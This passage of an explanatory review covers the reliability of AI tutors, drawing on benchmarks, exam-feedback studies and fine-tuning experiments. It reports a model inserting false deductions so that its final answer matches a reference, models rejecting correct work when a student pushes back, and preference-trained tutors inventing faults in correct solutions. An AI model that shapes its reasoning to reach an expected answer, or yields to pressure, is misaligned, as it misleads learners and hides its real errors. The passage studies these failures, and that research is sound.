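| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

A reference solution helped most of the models, but even the best one missed the first error in more than a third of the easier solutions. The scoring was strict, and a model got no credit if it described the mistake correctly but gave the number of the next step. A tutor that made this error could still help a student if its explanation was right.

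The corrected version helped because a reference solution often takes a different route from the student's. In one example, the student used six steps and an unknown x, while the reference used three steps and no unknown, so there was little to compare line by line. The best predictor of whether a model would find the error was how closely the reference matched the student's work up to that point. The model's ability to solve the problem itself was among the weakest predictors.

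Qwen2.5-72B-Math was fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, but when it had to correct a student's solution, it often left the original mistake in place and added false deductions further down so that the final answer matched the reference. In one such case, it could solve the same step correctly when it worked on the problem alone. A tutor that corrected work this way would give the student a right answer but leave the original mistake in the solution and add new ones.

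### Whether the limit is architectural

Yasir and colleagues' results are a poor fit for their suggestion that the failures in logic reflect "architectural rather than informational limits". They base this suggestion on the fact that the failures persisted whatever information the tutor had. But all seven models are transformers, and a limit in that shared design should push them in the same direction. Instead, Gemini accepted most wrong steps and Llama rejected nearly all of them. This difference seems more likely to come from training, or from how each model processed the prompt. The researchers also expect fine-tuning to improve the classifications, which would be surprising if the architecture were the cause.

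The share of variation due to the model is also hard to interpret, because each model judged only steps that it had written itself in the role of the student. In the companion study, 56% of DeepSeek's steps and 53% of Gemini's were optimal before any feedback, against 21% of GPT-4.1's, so the mistakes left for DeepSeek and Gemini to judge may have been subtler. A model may also accept a wrong step as a tutor because of the same faulty reasoning that led it to write the step as a student. Differences between models therefore reflect the steps they were given as well as their ability to judge them. Having all seven models judge the same steps would have separated these effects, and using steps by real students would have been even better.

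Nobody seems to have rerun the 516 proof states on models from late 2026. The closest related test is ProofGrid, a set of tasks in which models write, check and repair formal proofs, many of them in propositional logic, and a program verifies the results. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports that on one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and the later Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. Models also often wrote proofs containing a faulty inference that they rejected when shown it on its own, so at least some of their mistakes come from failing to apply an ability they have.

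The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from engineering. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars used in bridges and roofs. In one part of the test, a simulated student showed the model a full solution containing a single error and asked whether it was right. The model succeeded only if it said the work was wrong and named the first wrong step. Without a reference solution, the models succeeded in 90.4% to 100% of cases.

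These errors were more clear-cut than most students' errors. A program had inserted only two kinds into otherwise perfect solutions: reversed signs in an equation for turning forces, and swapped labels for bars under tension and compression. The correct solutions also followed the standard method, so the test provides little evidence about how tutors judge valid but unusual methods.

The same models were much less dependable when a student doubted correct work. The simulated student insisted that the answer was wrong, said that friends, the professor and the textbook all disagreed with it, and asked where the mistake was. Counting only problems that each model had solved correctly on its own, the best model failed to confirm the student's correct solution in 1.6% of cases and the worst in 50%. Training that rewards agreement with the user may contribute to this over-rejection. Apostolakis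 and colleagues didn't also ask neutrally about the same correct work, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault rather than the pressure. But the best models' low rates show that current systems can avoid the problem.

On harder proofs, newer models are still too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts with experts' on 888 machine-written proofs from undergraduate to doctoral level. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but also 62.1% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted only 26.7% of the invalid proofs but rejected 21.1% of the valid ones. Its explanations, which a student needs in order to fix a proof, were less reliable than its verdicts. It rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the share fell to 55.1% when the explanation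 also had to agree with the experts' account of the error.

These proofs are a hard test because the researchers kept the ones on which an automatic checker gave inconsistent verdicts, and the mathematics is far beyond a first course in logic. Error rates on routine homework are probably much lower, though the benchmark gives no figure for them.

How a developer words the request may also matter. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted some impossible designs when asked for a full answer. When given a new set of designs and asked only whether each was feasible, these two models rejected all the impossible ones and none of the valid ones. A developer could likewise have a tutor judge the student's step in a separate request, before it writes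 any encouragement.

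## Wrong explanations in feedback on university exams

Writing feedback on an exam answer is simpler than holding a tutoring dialogue, because the model writes one text per answer and the lecturer can supply the correct solution. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch measured how often a model still made mistakes under these conditions.

### A mock exam in statistics

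In January 2024, 70 students on an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich took a mock exam of 38 tasks on an online platform. For each answer, the platform sent the task, the student's answer, the lecturer's solution and the marking guidelines to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote feedback in German. Most students attempted every task, so the exam produced 2,389 feedback texts, about 34 per student.

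One of the researchers, who also marks the real exam, read all the texts and flagged the faulty ones. A second researcher then checked the flags, and the two settled eight disagreements by discussion. The second check seems to have covered only flagged texts, so the count would not include errors that the first reader missed. However, the researchers flagged anything that might confuse a beginner, including stray English words in German sentences, so the count is not limited to false statements about statistics.

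They found at least one error in 167 texts (7.0%), an average of 2.4 faulty texts per student. The rate was about 11% for feedback on wrong answers and under 3% for feedback on correct ones. A model can confirm a correct answer just by matching it to the lecturer's solution, but explaining a mistake requires working out what the student did.

A newer exam shows the same pattern. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 mark a handwritten computer graphics exam from April 2026. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, judged 400 pieces of the model's feedback and found 95.0% fully accurate. Accuracy was 92.8% where students had lost marks and 97.8% where they had earned full marks. A single drawing question accounted for 12 of the 20 faulty pieces, and on the other questions only 2.1% of the feedback was faulty. The newer model probably explains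 part of the drop in faulty feedback from 7.0%, but the courses also differed, and AlGhamdi was the only person who judged the feedback.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

Herklotz and colleagues counted the most common errors in the statistics feedback:

| Error | Texts |
|---|---|
| Read the data from an earlier table instead of the one for the task | 34 |
| Treated a yes/no variable as a number | 30 |
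| Showed one formula for chi-squared, a measure of association, but explained another | 14 |
| Treated 0.3021 euros and 30 cents as different answers | 10 |
| Confused an ordinal variable with a nominal one | 8 |
| Presented Spearman's correlation as suitable only for continuous variables | 6 |

The errors in the remaining 65 or so faulty texts varied widely. In one text, GPT-4 added birds and fish to a table about cats and dogs. In others, it misspelled technical terms or marked students down for using an intermediate value that the exam had provided.

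The two most common errors each came from a single task, and together they made up 38% of the faulty texts. In one of these tasks, students had to find quartiles, the values that cut ordered data into quarters. One student received feedback from GPT-4 that the calculation was basically correct but used the wrong table, when it was GPT-4 that had used the wrong data.

The yes/no variable appeared in a formula for predicting how much a household spends on its summer holiday:

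spending = 259.02 + 0.27891 × income − 66.72 × children

Here "children" is 1 if the household has any children and 0 if it has none, so a household with an income of €2,700 and two children is predicted to spend €945.36. GPT-4 multiplied 66.72 by 2, which should have brought its total to 878.64, but it still gave 945.36, presumably copied from the lecturer's solution. A student would see the right answer but wrongly learn that every additional child lowers the prediction by €66.72.

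The chi-squared feedback was more confusing than false. Both formulas are valid and give the same value, and the course had taught both. But the explanation students read began with calculating expected values, and the formula next to it doesn't use them.

### Confusing ordered and unordered categories

A nominal variable has categories with no order, such as types of pet. An ordinal variable has ordered categories, such as levels of satisfaction, although the gaps between them may not be equal. Both types have a mode, the most frequent category, but a median, the middle value, exists only if the data can be put in order.

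In eight texts, GPT-4 confused an ordinal variable with a purely nominal one. One stated that a median can be found on either a nominal or an ordinal scale, as long as the data can be ordered. This is wrong because nominal data by definition have no order, though the condition makes the sentence sound careful.

Suppose 11 people rate a course. Four are very dissatisfied, one is neutral, three are satisfied and three are very satisfied. The median, which is the sixth rating in order, is "satisfied". A student who thinks the scale is nominal would discard the order and report the mode, which is "very dissatisfied", even though six of the 11 people were satisfied or better.

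The mistake would also affect later work. To find out whether people who attend more classes are more satisfied, the student could use Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks and so works for ordinal data. A student who thought the scale was nominal would probably use chi-squared, which gives the same value whatever the order of the categories and so can't show whether satisfaction rises or falls with attendance. The six texts that presented Spearman's correlation as a tool for continuous variables would lead students to the same poor choice.

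GPT-4's sentence about the median could also cause the opposite mistake. A student might list pet owners under cat, dog and fish, then report the middle one as the median pet, even though reordering the animals could change the answer.

### Errors that students notice and errors that they don't

Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors into two classes by their likely effect on students. The first contains errors that are fairly easy to notice, such as a mistranslated word or the refusal to accept 0.3021 euros for 30 cents. These mainly frustrate or distract students, though they could still mislead someone who was unsure of the answer. The second contains wrong explanations in convincing language, such as the confusion over ordinal variables. Students may absorb these without noticing the error.

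The researchers expect the unnoticed errors to do more long-term harm, but they did not measure this. They gave no later test to compare students who had received faulty explanations with those who had not, and they did not record which errors students noticed. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as rather or very useful. They may have noticed few errors, or noticed some and still found the rest of the feedback useful.

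The expectation is plausible, and the researchers also suggest that noticing an error could help a student who then spends more time on the question. But they don't report how many of the 167 texts fall into each class, and the numbers would depend on the student. A student who typed the holiday formula into a calculator would get 878.64 and know that something was wrong, while one who only read the feedback would probably miss the error.

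### How one wrong force changes an answer

Errors of both kinds also occur in engineering statics, the study of forces on objects at rest. Deutsch and Oca (2026) review earlier work in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* and describe three common errors. Models split angled forces into the wrong components, confuse tension with compression, and add non-existent forces to free-body diagrams, sketches of all the forces on one object.

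Take a crate that weighs 200 newtons (N) and rests on a floor. A rope pulls it with a force of 100 N at 30° above the horizontal, and friction can resist a sideways force of up to half the force with which the crate presses on the floor. To find out whether the crate moves, a student splits the pull into two components:

- horizontal: 100 × cos 30° = 86.6 N
- upward: 100 × sin 30° = 50 N

The upward component supports part of the crate's weight, so the crate presses on the floor with 200 − 50 = 150 N. Friction can then resist at most 75 N, which is less than 86.6 N, so the crate slides.

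Now suppose a tutor swaps sine and cosine, which gives a horizontal component of 50 N and an upward component of 86.6 N. The crate would press down with 113.4 N and friction could resist up to 56.7 N, so the crate would not move. This conclusion is wrong, because the crate does move, but a student who checked only the arithmetic after the swap would find no mistake, since each line follows correctly from the one before.

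Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, found all three kinds of error in models from 2024. In one problem, the support under a truss pushed up with 700 kilonewtons (kN) on the joint where a sloping bar began. The bar had to push back down, so it was in compression, with a force of 841 kN. GPT-4o calculated the force correctly but labelled it tension. A bar in tension would also pull the joint up, and nothing would hold it down. An engineer who trusted the label might replace the bar with a cable, which can't carry compression.

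The other problem involved a beam with its whole load of 40 kN on an overhanging end. The load tips the beam around the nearer support, which pushes up with 50 kN, while the far support holds the beam down with 10 kN. GPT-4o gave upward forces of 10 and 30 kN, and o1-preview gave 30 and 10 kN. Each pair adds up to 40 kN, so a student would have to check the turning forces as well as the vertical ones to see that the beam was out of balance. GPT-4o still got the supports wrong after the researchers showed it a nearly identical worked example.

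Having the models calculate with the programming language Python didn't prevent these mistakes. On a simpler task, multiplying a mass by an acceleration, GPT-4o's answers were off by an average of 13.7% over 100 trials. When Hope and colleagues told it to use Python, every answer was correct. They kept that instruction for the truss and the beam, but the models still set up the wrong equations or misread the signs of their results.

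The best current models rarely fail on problems like these. In the October 2026 truss benchmark by Apostolakis and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% of the problems, which each combined text and a diagram. GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, scored lowest at 64.5%, so the choice of model still matters a great deal. The benchmark's error-finding test did not score explanations, so a model could get full marks while giving the student a wrong explanation.

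### Feedback on physics solutions and diagrams

Explanations matter more in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025), which describes a feedback system for entrants to the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. The system used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the prompt for each problem included the relevant concepts, assumptions and formulas from an expert solution. Students received feedback on a first attempt, revised their solution, and received feedback again.

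Two raters found errors in 13 of 64 such cases, or 20%, though students' comments mentioned errors in only two. Each case covered two short texts, so the rate per text was probably nearer 10%, similar to the rate for wrong answers in the statistics exam. The errors included missing terms, false physical assumptions and unsuitable strategies. GPT-4o twice rejected a correct solution because the student had drawn the coordinate axes in an unusual direction.

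Diagrams cause further errors. In *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, Culleton and Chang (2026) had ChatGPT-5 generate 25 statics questions in words. It solved all of them, but only 17 when the researchers redrew them as diagrams and 15 when they also changed the numbers. Culleton and Chang blame weak multi-step reasoning more than poor image recognition. But ChatGPT-5 had solved the same multi-step problems from text, so it seems more likely that it had trouble reading the diagrams or using what it had read.

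Deutsch and Oca tested GPT-5.1, from November 2025, on screenshots of multiple-choice questions about basic physics concepts, asking each question 100 times. It chose the right answer in 76% of attempts in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. It had to reply with a single letter, and might have done better if it could write out its reasoning. On two of the mechanics questions it chose the same wrong answer all 100 times, so taking its most common answer would not have corrected those errors.

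Diagrams that students draw themselves are even harder, because the model has to judge them as well as read them. *SketchJudge* (2026) describes a student's drawing of the forces on a ball at rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, accepted the drawing because it showed the right kinds of force in roughly the right directions. The model missed that the forces, as drawn, didn't balance, so the ball could not have stayed at rest.

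The same model was too lenient with a handwritten solution in electromagnetism, according to *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026). The student had substituted a wrong value early in the solution, which made the field strength and then the acceleration wrong. Gemini treated this as a small numerical slip and awarded 4 marks out of 5 for the correct method that followed, while the human marker awarded 1. The student would conclude that the physics was sound and only the arithmetic needed attention.

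In AlGhamdi's computer graphics exam, Claude Opus 4.6 gave fully accurate feedback on only 3 of the 11 drawings that had lost marks. It sometimes recognised that a shape was right but missed that the student had drawn it on the wrong axes. One student joined the points incorrectly but wrote "not stripes" beside the drawing, and the model relied on the note and awarded full marks. AlGhamdi recommends that a person review every drawing.

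## What fine-tuning did to the accuracy of small tutor models

Most of the tutors described so far were large general models that worked from a prompt. A school that wants to run a tutor on its own computers needs a much smaller model, which may make many errors until it is fine-tuned for teaching. In June 2026, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar published *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, which counts the factual errors of three small models from 2025 before and after this fine-tuning. Two of them, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, are open models from Alibaba with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The third, GPT-4.1-nano, is the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family.

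The models had to write the tutor's next reply after a student presented work on a mathematics problem. Training raised Qwen3-8B's factuality rate, the share of replies free of factual error, from 13.7% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came in the first of two training stages.

### Imitating tutors' replies

The first stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The researchers cut each training conversation at every point where the tutor speaks. The conversation up to that point is the input, and the tutor's actual reply is the target. The model computes a probability for each successive piece of the target, and training adjusts the parameters to raise those probabilities. The penalty for each piece is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 3.0 at 5%.

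The penalty depends only on that probability. If the target is "Two of them have 5 children each", the digit 5 counts no more than the word "them", even though changing the digit would make the sentence false.

SocraTeach, a set of dialogues on primary-school problems, supplied 86% of the nearly 200,000 target replies. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) created it in *SocraticLM* by having GPT-4 play a teacher who asked guiding questions, a student with one of six profiles, such as poor calculation, and a "dean" who revised the teacher's replies before the student saw them. Another 18,609 target replies came from MathDial, in which human teachers tutored simulated students.

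Petukhova and colleagues made the remaining 9,647 themselves, treating solutions written by language models as students' work. If a solution was wrong, they gave GPT-5 the correct solution and an explanation of the error, and had it write a tutor's reply. For correct solutions, GPT-5 wrote 100 general two-sentence replies, which the researchers recombined into 10,000. A typical one is "You got it right. Would you like more practice?"

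### Training on better and worse replies

The second stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies to the same student. For each pair, GPT-4.1 made GPT-5's reply to a wrong solution worse in one respect, changing as little as possible. The worse version might contain a false statement, fail to show that there was a mistake, miss the student's misconception, give away the final answer or be unclear. There are 29,390 pairs, exactly five for each of the 5,878 wrong solutions, so about a fifth of them concern factual errors.

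In one example, a petrol tank is 7/8 full, and using 12 gallons leaves it half full. A student asked for the tank's capacity sets up the correct equation, (7/8)x − 12 = (1/2)x, but then turns it into 7x − 96 = 4x + 96 and gets 64 gallons. The 96 should be on only one side, which gives 7x = 4x + 96 and a capacity of 32 gallons. GPT-5's reply was a question about which side gets the 96. The version with a factual error stated that 64 was correct. The version that gave away the answer showed the working to 32, and it counted as worse even though it was true.

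For one pair, the preference loss is

loss = −w × log σ(β × log r⁺ − β × log r⁻)

where r⁺ = π(y⁺ given x) / π₀(y⁺ given x) and r⁻ = π(y⁻ given x) / π₀(y⁻ given x). The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the input, which is the dialogue and any extra information the tutor has.
- y⁺ is the better reply, and y⁻ is the worse one.
- π is the probability that the model now gives to a whole reply, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage gives to it. The ratios r⁺ and r⁻ therefore measure how much more or less likely each reply has become.
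- β controls how closely the model should stay to the frozen copy. The researchers set it to 0.3.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- w is the weight of the pair. It is 1 for most pairs and 0.5 for those about clarity, because many of the "unclear" replies turned out to be harmless paraphrases.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this loss without the weight w. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which widens the gap between the two replies in each pair.

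At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69 for a pair with full weight. If the better reply becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, r⁺/r⁻ is 4 and the loss falls to 0.51. The loss falls by the same amount if the better reply becomes half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely, because the ratio is again 4. Here both replies have lost probability, which must have gone to other replies. The formula has no term for those other replies, one of which might give the tank's capacity as 46 gallons.

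The formula also contains no calculation to check. Whether a reply is true affects training only through the choice of which reply to label as better. If GPT-5's reply contained an arithmetic error, training would still favour it over the worse version. The pairs about factual errors can teach a model to avoid false statements like those in the examples, but only testing can show how far that carries over to new problems.

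In practice, both replies do sometimes become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. They found that the effect tends to be stronger when the model represents the two replies in similar ways. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also describes the preferred reply losing probability while the gap between it and the rejected reply widens.

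The tutor pairs might be prone to this problem because GPT-4.1 kept most of the wording of each original reply, but nobody has tested whether it occurred. Petukhova and colleagues added a small penalty for making the better reply less likely. With their weight of 0.005, halving the probability of that reply raises the loss by at most 0.0035, while the wider gap in the example above lowers it by 0.19.

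### Factuality rates before and after training

The researchers trained the Qwen models on four sets of inputs. The first contained only the dialogue. The others added a flag showing whether the student's solution was correct, a reference solution, or both. GPT-5 then checked 1,000 test replies from each model, using the reference solution, the flag and an example of a good reply. A reply failed if it contained even one factual error.

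| Model and training | Inputs | All replies | Student wrong | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | not stated | 13.7% | 2.1% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | dialogue | 46.3% | 21.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | with flag | 55.6% | 35.9% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | with solution | 49.7% | 26.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | with both | 59.7% | 39.7% | 78.1% |
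| Qwen3-8B, both stages | dialogue | 48.4% | 42.2% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, both stages | with flag | 39.2% | 28.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, both stages | with solution | 51.5% | 38.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, both stages | with both | 60.1% | 42.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, 20,000 extra pairs | with both | 70.1% | 57.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, untuned | not stated | 38.1% | 15.9% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, imitation | with both | 84.4% | 75.6% | 92.5% |
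| GPT-4.1-nano, both stages | with both | 66.7% | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| SocraticLM | dialogue | 50.2% | 51.2% | 49.3% |
| TutorRL-7B | dialogue | 39.8% | 33.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, untuned | not stated | 96.2% | 97.5% | 95.0% |

(In the dialogue datasets, the flag marks every student turn before the last as not correct, so the "student wrong" group may include work that was sound but unfinished.)

The size of the improvement depends on what information the untuned Qwen models received, which the researchers don't state. They also don't state what GPT-4.1-nano or GPT-5 received, though they do say that two existing tutors, SocraticLM and TutorRL-7B, received only the dialogue. If the untuned Qwen3-8B received only the dialogue, its score should be compared with 46.3%, and the rest of the gain came from extra information and further training. If it also received the flag and the solution, its score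 should be compared with 59.7% to measure the effect of imitation. In either case, imitation added at least 32 percentage points.

The untuned rates are surprisingly low for models that can do school mathematics. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an older model of about the same size, on a set of tutoring tasks, and it scored 87% on solving problems but only 4% on correcting students' mistakes. The untuned Qwen3 models may also have low rates because they are weak at commenting on other people's work, more than at solving problems.

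After imitation training, the yes-or-no error flag helped Qwen3-8B more than the reference solution did. The flag added 9.3 points and the solution added 3.4, while for Qwen3-4B the gains were 13.0 and 5.5 points. With the flag, the model doesn't have to decide whether there is an error, whereas to use a reference solution it still has to compare it with the student's work, which even larger models often did badly in the error-finding tests.

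A tutor in a real classroom would need a source for that flag. Petukhova and colleagues describe the results they got with the flag or the solution as upper bounds, because a program that solved the problem and checked the student's work would make mistakes. They suggest building tutors from separate components for solving, checking and replying.

### Finding fault with correct work

Preference optimisation raised the overall factuality rate by less than 5 points in six of the eight comparisons with the Qwen models. In the other two, the rate fell by 10 and 16 points, and the rate for GPT-4.1-nano fell by almost 18 points.

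The pattern is more regular when the results are split by whether the student was right. For the Qwen models, the factuality rate rose in seven of the eight comparisons when the student was wrong and fell in seven of the eight when the student was right. This is probably because every training pair began with a wrong solution, so confirming the student's work was never the better reply. A model trained on these pairs may learn to look for a mistake even when there is none.

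One of GPT-4.1-nano's replies fits this explanation. A student correctly calculated that Tommy raised $221 by selling 43 brownies at $3 each and 23 slices of cheesecake at $4 each. After imitation training, the model congratulated the student and offered a summary. After preference optimisation, it asked whether "23 slices of cheesecake" meant 23 × $4 or 4 × 23. The two products are equal, so the question could only make the student doubt a correct step.

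An experiment by Liu and colleagues, who used imitation training, also supports the explanation that models learn to find fault when their training data contains too little correct student work. When they retrained their tutor without 4,000 extra exchanges in which the student answered correctly, the share of correct answers it recognised fell from 98% to 58%. An obvious remedy would be to add pairs in which the better reply confirms a correct solution, but Petukhova and colleagues didn't try this.

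The 16-point fall, in Qwen3-8B with the flag alone, was of a different kind. GPT-5 put 61% of that model's failures in a residual class that covers invented student names, typing errors and unrelated examples, compared with 5% before preference optimisation. Most pairs probably had no text of this kind in either reply, so the result is consistent with probability moving to replies outside the pairs. Petukhova and colleagues don't report the probabilities needed to check this.

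### How the two existing tutors learned

SocraticLM and TutorRL-7B were trained as tutors, but their factuality rates were only 50.2% and 39.8%. Liu and colleagues made SocraticLM by fine-tuning ChatGLM3-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, on SocraTeach. When they used the tutoring dialogues alone, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 62.4% to 31.2%. Training it afterwards on a smaller number of ordinary worked problems brought its accuracy back up to 60.6%.

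TutorRL-7B learned by reinforcement learning, which means that it held conversations with a simulated student and training favoured the conversations that earned a high reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues defined the reward for a whole conversation as

reward = s + (p − 1) × λ

Here s is the share of the simulated student's attempts that reach the right answer after the conversation, p is 1 if every language-model judge accepts the tutor's teaching and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the student succeeds in six of eight attempts, s is 0.75. With λ also at 0.75, the reward is 0.75 if all the judges accept the teaching and 0 if any of them rejects it.

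For this reward, a program checks some of the mathematics by comparing the student's final answers with the known one. But a tutor can make a false statement halfway through and still earn the full reward if the student reaches the right answer anyway and the judges approve. The judges looked for two faults, giving away the answer and unhelpful teaching.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserved the existing skills of Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 86.8% before training and 86.1% after, and its F1 score for judging whether a student's solution was correct was 0.63 before and at least 0.64 after. Preference optimisation also preserved both skills. However, training the same base model to imitate conversations that the judges had accepted reduced its accuracy to 79.5% and its F1 score to 0.27.

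Petukhova and colleagues don't report how well their tuned models solve problems, so their training may have caused a similar, unmeasured decline. Success in teaching simulated students is also no substitute for checking facts. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes another 8-billion-parameter tutor, which learned from replies scored by how likely a simulated student was to answer correctly and by GPT-4o's rating of the teaching. A false hint could score well on the first measure if the simulated student was likely to answer correctly despite it.

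### Wrong numbers and wrong judgements

Petukhova and colleagues read the replies of Qwen3-8B after both stages and found that it often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's solution. So they automatically created 20,000 more pairs by changing numbers in good replies. For example, they might pair a reply containing 6 × 8 with a worse copy containing 6 × 9. Repeating the preference stage with these pairs raised the factuality rate from 60.1% to 70.1%.

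The published percentages make it possible to count the failures of each kind among the 1,000 replies:

| What GPT-5 found wrong | Untuned | Both stages | With extra pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or changed a detail of the problem | 323 | 124 | 69 |
| Gave incorrect feedback or an incorrect solution | 435 | 162 | 144 |
| Invented a detail of the student's work | 100 | 93 | 64 |
| Other | 5 | 20 | 22 |
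| Total | 863 | 399 | 299 |

The extra pairs cut misstatements of the problem by 44%, but incorrect feedback by only 11%. This makes sense, since a model can learn to copy numbers correctly without getting better at judging whether a step is valid. Incorrect feedback made up almost half of the remaining errors.

The clearest example of a wrong number in the paper's appendix comes from TutorRL-7B. In one problem, Max has eight children. Six of them have eight children each and the other two have five each, so Max has 6 × 8 + 2 × 5 = 58 grandchildren. The student subtracted one child from each of the six larger families for no reason and got 6 × 7 + 2 × 5 = 52.

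TutorRL-7B's reply repeated the student's wrong number by confirming 6 × 7 as correct. It also gave the other two three children each, a number that appears nowhere in the problem. A student who accepted both statements would get 42 + 6 = 48, which is further from 58 than the original answer. The final version of Qwen3-8B did much better on this problem. Its reply quoted the student's remark about subtracting one and included a question about the reason for it.

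### How far the factuality rates can be trusted

GPT-5 rated its own replies, so its 96.2% may be too high. Its other ratings show signs of such a bias. It rated 76% of its own factual replies as giving the student a clear next step, but LoMTL, a small model trained to rate tutoring, put the share at 20%. Petukhova and colleagues found that GPT-5 often wrote out the whole solution, which leaves the student little to do.

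The tuned models may have benefited too, because GPT-5 wrote the example replies for two of the four test datasets and the tuned models had been trained to imitate replies of that kind. Still, only a very strong bias could explain the gap between GPT-5 and the final Qwen3-8B, which failed 261 more replies. GPT-5 also gave the untuned GPT-4.1-nano a rate of only 38.1%, so it did not favour every OpenAI model.

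A more basic problem is that a tutor can avoid factual errors by saying very little. For the problem about Max, SocraticLM asked, "How many children does Max have?" The question states nothing false, but the student already knew the answer and had made the mistake elsewhere. Petukhova and colleagues believe that such general questions partly explain SocraticLM's 50.2%.

Their other ratings help to measure this. For replies that passed the factuality check, GPT-5 also judged whether they clearly identified the student's mistake. The percentages imply that these ratings cover only students whose work was not correct. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of replies to such students that were both factual and clear about the mistake:

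| Model and training | Factual | Of these, identified the mistake | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation with both aids | 39.7% | 42.6% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B, with extra pairs | 57.0% | 57.1% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, untuned | 15.9% | 81.6% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, imitation | 75.6% | 47.2% | 36% |
| SocraticLM | 51.2% | 4.6% | 2% |
| TutorRL-7B | 33.4% | 27.5% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 94.0% | 92% |

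SocraticLM drops to last place on this measure. GPT-4.1-nano's factual replies became vaguer after imitation, so part of its jump from 38.1% to 84.4% probably came from making fewer claims, but the share of its replies that met both standards nearly tripled. The untuned Qwen3-8B can't have scored above 2.1%, the share of its replies to these students that were factual, so its rise to 33% is a real improvement. Like the July test of four newer models, this measure penalises deliberate vagueness.

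Human raters rated the final Qwen3-8B more favorably than GPT-5 did. Ten students and professors of language technology compared pairs of replies from the two models, with the correct solution in view. They could call the replies equally good or equally bad, and they preferred Qwen3-8B's in 54.3% of cases. Their most common complaints about GPT-5 were that it revealed the final answer and left too little of the reasoning to the student.

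That preference doesn't contradict the factuality rates. The raters' instructions allowed minor inaccuracies, but GPT-5's instructions did not. The raters also considered teaching style, so a reply that gives away the answer can lose to a less accurate one. And the 54.3% is only 19 of 35 dialogues, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%.

### What the remaining errors mean for a conversation

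Even at the improved rates, few long conversations would be free of error. The ten-reply calculation used for the algebra dialogues gives about 3% of conversations without factual faults for the final Qwen3-8B, 18% for GPT-4.1-nano after imitation and 68% for GPT-5. These shares would be higher if errors clustered in some conversations, and some of the faults GPT-5 counted, such as an invented name, would not harm a student.

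Newer small models are now available, including those from the Qwen3.5 family tested in *PluraMath* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical reasoning in many languages, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the tutor training with them. Among the 2025 models, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's factuality rate about fivefold. Even with a reference solution and a reliable flag in its prompt, however, the best version of that model made a factual error in three out of ten replies, and in more than four out of ten when the student was wrong.

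## Why further training leaves errors in place

After its training as a tutor, the best version of Qwen3-8B still made a factual error in three out of ten replies. Researchers have offered four explanations for why errors remain after this kind of training. Developers' tests may reward guessing. Fine-tuning may teach a manner of speaking more easily than the knowledge behind it. A model trained on students' words may pick up their mistakes, and a model trained on people's approval may learn to agree with the people giving it. Most of the evidence comes from general language models, and some of the explanations fit an algebra tutor much better than others.

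### Tests that reward a guess

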